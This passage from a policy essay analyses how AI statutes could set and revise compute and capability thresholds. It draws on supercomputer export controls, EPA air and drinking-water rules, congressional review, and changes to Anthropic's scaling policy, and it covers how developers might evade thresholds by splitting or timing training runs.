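Suppose five successive tests of a model give time horizons of 17, 15, 18, 14 and 11 hours. With a single limit of 16 hours, the model enters and leaves the category twice, and its developer has to start and stop its safeguards each time. A statute can prevent this by setting an entry limit of 16 hours and an exit limit of 12. The model then stays covered until the fifth test. The statute could also require a second result below 12 before the duties end. The AI Act has a weaker protection of this kind, which makes a provider wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider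 a designation.

The drawback is that two models with the same score can be treated differently. A model that scores 14 hours stays in the category if it once scored 17, while a rival that has always scored 14 stays out. The gap between the limits should therefore be no wider than the usual variation between repeated tests. If that variation were as wide as METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose upper end is eight times its lower end, the gap would have to be so wide that few models ever left the category, and the agency would do better to improve the test first.

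Separate margins cannot correct a test that is consistently wrong. If a test harness makes every model look weak, all the results will fall below the entry limit. The agency should also be able to reclassify models when it finds a fault in the test, without waiting for new results on each one.

### How the evidence differs from air pollution

American regulators have tightened limits on fine particles using evidence that AI agencies lack. Particles vary in composition, but 10 micrograms per cubic metre is the same quantity of pollution in every review. Monitors measure it by standard methods, and researchers have decades of health data. AI models change within months, testers disagree about how to score them, and there are few recorded cases of the worst harms, so no agency can yet estimate how deaths vary with a model's time horizon.

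The two cases differ partly in how widely the estimates varied. EPA's 2024 standard also depended on a disputed choice of method, but the disputed averages were 13.5 and 9.3 micrograms, while METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours.

AI regulators also have an advantage over EPA, which relies largely on cohort studies, because AI testers can run experiments. Testers can give the same model the same task a hundred times, change only the harness, or randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, as Hong and colleagues did. An agency could commission a larger trial and have results within a year, although the models would have changed by then.

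Several parts of the environmental procedure would still work for AI. An agency could keep its summary of the science separate from its decision, so that readers can tell the evidence from the policy choices. A statute could also require the agency to respond to an outside panel's advice, and let it revise a threshold early without a full review.

A review every five years would be far too slow. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when these no longer hold. They also recommend combining periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. For a capability test, the assumptions would include the model's version, its harness and how much text it could process. A finding of low capability would then expire when the developer released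 a stronger version or a better harness became available.

An AI panel would also need to settle how to score a test before anyone sees the results, which air quality reviewers rarely have to do. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for producing a virus to a fifth of the original because participants had too little material to reach it. They did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group. If a test proves faulty, a panel could likewise correct the scoring before it learns which models would cross the threshold.

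## Protection against stalled, weakened or excessive revision

A power to revise thresholds can fail even when courts uphold it. An agency may leave a threshold in place long after it is outdated, weaken it without good reason, or extend it to models the legislature never meant to regulate. Older laws contain safeguards against each of these failures, but every safeguard has drawbacks.

### The supercomputer limits

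American export controls on supercomputers measured a machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the level above which an exporter needed a licence. From 1996, the figures are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia:

| Date of change | Licence level in MTOPS |
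|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The level rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling every year on average. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS and would have needed a licence under the 1994 limit.

Congress slowed part of this process. In 1997, it required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia and China, amid reports that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute had obtained American computers. If one of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. Clinton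 (2000), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, told Congress that most of his latest increases would apply immediately but two would have to wait.

The two levels soon diverged. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the licence level rose to 28,000 immediately in August 2000, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. By then, President Clinton had announced the increase to 85,000. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, after the House voted 415 to 8 for the change.

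The wait was supposed to give Congress time to study the President's reasons. He had to report whether other countries sold comparable computers, list all the potential military uses of such computers, and assess what those uses meant for national security. For the 2002 increase, he reported that ten companies would soon sell machines of 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one did. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. The increase took effect anyway because Congress had attached no consequence to a poor report.

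The metric proved much harder to change than the threshold. A Stanford study concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. By 2000, people had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence level for a single machine. But the 1997 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, let the President change only the "composite theoretical performance level", which was measured in MTOPS.

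The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally replaced MTOPS in April 2006, more than ten years after the Stanford study. For a computer with one type of processor, the new formula is

adjusted peak performance = w × R,

where R is the peak rate in trillions of high-precision operations per second. The weight w is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The Bureau gave vector machines more weight because they were more useful for national security. With a limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary one above 2.5 trillion.

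Congress never updated the 1997 law, which still refers to MTOPS. Officials raised the main control level several times but "repeatedly overlooked" a level of 500 MTOPS in their own rules on reviewing licence applications. An AI statute that uses a compute threshold in several places should define it once and refer back to that definition. It should also let the agency replace the metric, with the same notice and reasons that it must give when changing the number.

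### Strict defaults

When an agency misses a deadline, the old threshold usually stays in force, as it would have under SB 1047. Congress did the opposite in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. It required EPA to decide how companies must treat each listed hazardous waste before disposing of it on land, and Congress set deadlines for three groups of wastes between 1988 and 1990. If EPA missed either of the first two deadlines, companies could still put those wastes in landfills, under extra conditions. If EPA had set no treatment standard for a waste by 8 May 1990, the law banned all land disposal of that waste.

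EPA signed the last group of standards on the day of the deadline. Companies that produce waste normally gain from regulatory delay, but the default made them want EPA to act because they needed the standards to keep using landfills. The hurry may have weakened some of the standards, however. In 1992, the D.C. Circuit found some inadequate because companies could meet them by diluting a waste without treating its toxic contents.

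An AI statute could include a similar default:

*By 1 January each year, the agency shall publish a revised compute threshold or a reasoned decision to keep the existing one. If it does neither, the threshold falls to one third of its value until the agency acts.*

Cutting the threshold to one third after each missed deadline would match a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. A threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one missed deadline and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If efficiency had improved more slowly, this default would cover many harmless models. It could also overwhelm an agency that missed the deadline for lack of staff, by giving it more developers to supervise. A legislature could limit the default to one cut and require only notification and testing for newly covered models.

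A strict default also gives an agency a way to avoid scrutiny. An agency that wants a lower threshold could miss the deadline on purpose and never have to defend the new figure in court. An agency that wants to keep the old threshold could publish brief, weak reasons, although a court could review those.

When a revision stalls, the default should work against whoever gains from the delay. Officials raised the supercomputer export limits without a strict default because outdated limits hurt exporters, who lobbied for each increase. AI developers would do the same if a threshold covered too many models, but they have no such reason to complain when it misses dangerous ones.

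### Deadlines, petitions and expiry dates

A deadline is useful only if someone can enforce it. In Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but cannot supervise its general performance. A court can therefore enforce a duty to decide by 1 January far more easily than a duty to update a threshold "as needed".

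European law is similar. The Commission missed its legal deadline of December 2013 for adopting criteria to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals. Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in December 2015. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. A government suing over the AI Act's compute threshold would have no such deadline to rely on.

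Petitions let outsiders start a revision between scheduled reviews. Anyone can ask a US federal agency to change a rule, but the agency may take years to answer. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA must grant or deny certain petitions within 90 days, and the petitioner can sue if EPA denies the petition or misses the deadline. An AI statute could give the same right to a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in a model below the threshold, or to a developer with evidence that its model is harmless. The statute could require each petition to include new test results, to keep the number of petitions manageable.

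An expiry date forces a new decision, as with temporary drug orders, but it can also lead governments to improvise. The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the supercomputer limits, expired in August 2001. The President kept the regulations in force under emergency powers, and they still depended on those powers when they stopped using MTOPS in 2006. If a main compute threshold expired, those who wanted no threshold would only have to block its renewal. Expiry is better suited to emergency restrictions, because the ordinary rules still apply when those restrictions end.

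### Drinking water and the rule against weakening

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA must review each drinking-water standard at least every six years, and any revision must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". EPA can therefore tighten a limit when new evidence shows harm, but cannot relax one merely because it is expensive to meet.

The dispute over PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, shows how an agency might try to get around this rule. In April 2024, EPA set limits of 4 parts per trillion for two of them, PFOA and PFOS. It also set limits of 10 parts per trillion for three others and a separate limit for certain mixtures. In May 2025, under a new president, EPA announced that it would keep the first two limits but give water suppliers until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them, and that it planned to rescind the rest.

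In September 2025, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the limits it no longer wanted. It argued that it had adopted them unlawfully in 2024. By its account, the law required it to make a preliminary decision to regulate the chemicals before proposing limits, and it had done both at once. The rule against weakening limits arguably does not apply when a court strikes one down, because EPA has not revised it. A statute could close this gap by requiring the agency to defend existing limits, or by keeping a limit in force while the agency corrects a procedural mistake.

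The extension is a harder case because the limits for PFOA and PFOS would stay the same, but people could drink water that exceeds them for two more years. Whether this maintains their protection depends on whether the law only requires keeping the numerical limit or also requires protecting the people who drink the water. An AI statute should specify whether its rule against weakening covers compliance dates and enforcement as well as the threshold.

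Changing the metric can also hide a loosening of the rules. When the United States replaced MTOPS, 28 of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions no longer needed a licence, according to GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Officials could not document how they had chosen the new threshold of 0.75. An agency that replaces compute with a capability test should therefore publish a list of the models that would enter and leave the category.

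### Anthropic's revised policy

A company can weaken its own thresholds much more easily than an agency can. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and the safeguards for later. As Anterola and colleagues point out, version 3.0 of February 2026 dropped the category without setting either. Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities, but the policy no longer commits it to adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of cyber capability.

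Version 3.0 also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company calls safety "a collective action problem" and argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on several developers. On that view, a company that paused alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer.

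That is a reasonable argument against a promise that binds only one company. It is much weaker against a statute, which would also bind that company's domestic competitors, though foreign developers could still continue. The pledge to pause was also a commitment to act, unlike the cyber category, which had never triggered any safeguards and amounted to a promise to decide.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. Disclosure does not stop a developer from weakening its framework, but it gives regulators and competitors a chance to object.

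### When a threshold was too strict

A strict one-way rule would have worked badly for supercomputers. If the 1997 law had barred the President from raising the notification level above 2,000 MTOPS, exporters would have had to notify the government before shipping ordinary desktop computers to China in 2004. The same problem could arise with a compute threshold if testing showed that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations posed no serious danger, or if better defences made an old capability harmless. A regulator might also hesitate to set a cautious threshold that it could never relax.

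The drinking-water rule suggests a solution, because Congress worded it in terms of protection instead of a number. An AI statute could do the same:

*The agency may raise a threshold only if it finds, from tests of the models it would exempt, that expected harm will stay within the limit set by this Act.*

This clause protects the limit on harm while letting the agency correct the compute threshold, but the agency needs a credible estimate of harm to use the clause. Nobody has such an estimate for biological weapons, so in that case the clause would in practice prevent the agency from loosening the threshold. A legislature might accept that result for the worst dangers and use a less demanding test for others.

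### How far an agency may go

A legislature can prevent excessive changes by setting limits in advance. Under the 1997 computer law, the President could remove countries from the list that required notification, but not nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, such as Russia and China. Only Congress could make those changes, which were the most sensitive.

The legislature could limit how much an agency may change a compute threshold, for example to a factor of three a year in either direction. If methods improve sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 216 in three years to keep covering the same capability, but the agency could cut it only by a factor of 27, leaving it eight times too high. A sudden advance, such as the tenfold saving in pre-training that Epoch AI described, would immediately require a larger cut than the annual limit allows. The legislature could let the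 agency exceed the limit if it issues a temporary order or obtains legislative approval.

Limits on revision can also protect particular groups. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a general exemption for open-source models that an agency could narrow only on strong evidence. The agency would have to show that such models materially increase a specific risk, that milder restrictions would not be enough, and that the new restriction is narrowly tailored. The exemption would protect small developers better than a numerical limit alone, but the agency might take longer to respond to a dangerous open model.

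### Approval and disapproval by Congress

In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot let one of its houses cancel an agency's decision. Immigration officials had suspended the deportation of Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The House of Representatives overruled them under a law that allowed either house to do so. The Court held that this action changed Chadha's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which must pass both houses and go to the President for signature or veto. A statute that let the Senate alone block a new AI threshold would be unconstitutional for the same reason. In the EU, by contrast, either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act on its own.

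Congress still has lawful ways to control an agency. It can require a report and a waiting period, as it did for supercomputers, and pass a law during the wait if it objects. It can also provide that a change takes effect only if both houses approve it and the President signs, but then the old threshold remains if Congress does nothing. A sensible compromise would let the agency make changes within the numerical limits on its own and require approval for larger ones.

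The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets Congress disapprove most federal rules after an agency issues them. The agency must send each rule to both houses, and a major rule normally cannot take effect for at least 60 days. A resolution of disapproval needs a majority in both houses, and senators cannot filibuster it during the review period. It also needs the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Because presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own administration's rules, Congress mostly uses the Act soon after a change of president. It first did so in 2001, to cancel OSHA's standard on injuries from repetitive work.

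After Congress disapproves a rule, the agency cannot issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorises it. This could be a serious problem for a threshold that needs regular updates. If Congress rejected a cut from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations, a developer could argue that a cut to 4 × 10^25 two years later was substantially the same, even if new tests supported the new figure. An AI statute could avoid the dispute by stating that disapproval of one figure does not prevent the agency from proposing another on new evidence.

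### Notice and models already released

A legislature could promise six months' notice before a lower threshold takes effect, but developers could use that time to rush out models under the old rules. Applying the new threshold immediately would prevent this but disrupt training runs already under way.

The legislature could instead stagger the duties. Urgent and inexpensive ones, such as notifying the agency and protecting the model weights, could start soon after the revision, while the developer of a model already in training might have six months to complete a full risk assessment. The agency could shorten that period if a test revealed an immediate danger.

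Models released before a threshold changes need a separate rule. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A permanent exemption would be riskier, because a dangerous model remains just as dangerous after the threshold changes. It would also give developers a lasting reason to release models early. A statute can require a company to add safeguards to a model it still offers through its own servers, but a company that has published the weights can do little more than stop distributing them and warn users.

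### Splitting and timing training runs

Buyers could get around the supercomputer limits by clustering smaller machines, since the rules covered each machine separately. A developer could similarly try to split a model's training. If it used 6 × 10^25 operations and an affiliate then trained the same model further with another 6 × 10^25, neither run would cross a threshold of 10^26, but the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 prevents this by counting the original training and later modifications together.

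Cumulative counting can be unfair to small firms that modify someone else's model. A company that adds 10^22 operations to a model just below the threshold might push it over and acquire duties meant for a frontier developer. The legislature could count all training by affiliated companies together, and make an unrelated company responsible only if its own contribution was substantial. Groups of nominally independent companies could still exploit that exception, so the agency would need the power to examine their contracts and funding.

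Arnold and Bernardo think training compute is a hard measure to evade, but they see distilled models as a real obstacle. They suggest that developers file paperwork for only one of several similar models, but that rules against specific dangers also cover derivatives. A distilled model would not need its own full report, but its developer would still have to prevent people from using it to build a weapon.

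Timing is harder to police. A developer could stop training just below the threshold, release the model, and resume a month later. Cumulative counting would cover the later version but not the first. The agency could treat training as continuous if the developer already planned to resume when it released the model. But it should not treat every saving in compute as evasion, because developers also save compute to cut costs. If a model trained with less compute is just as dangerous, the remedy is a lower threshold or a capability test.

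### Safeguards and their price

| Failure | Safeguard | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The agency misses its review | Stricter threshold by default | May cover harmless models and overload the agency |
| Nobody can make the agency act | Fixed deadline that courts can enforce | Lawsuits take years, and rushed rules contain mistakes |
| New evidence arrives between reviews | Right to petition, with a deadline for the answer | Staff time spent on weak petitions |
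| The metric goes out of date | Power to replace it, with a list of models that enter and leave | Less certainty for developers |
| The agency weakens a threshold without good reason | Rule that expected harm must stay within the statutory limit | Hard to correct an overly strict threshold when nobody can estimate harm |
| The agency changes a threshold too far | Numerical limits, with legislative approval beyond them | Slow response to a sudden advance |
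| Emergency restrictions become permanent | Expiry date | Protection may lapse while the danger remains |
| A revision disrupts existing projects | Notice and staged duties | Developers may rush to release models |
| Developers split or time training runs | Cumulative counting across affiliates | More record-keeping and disputes over who is responsible |
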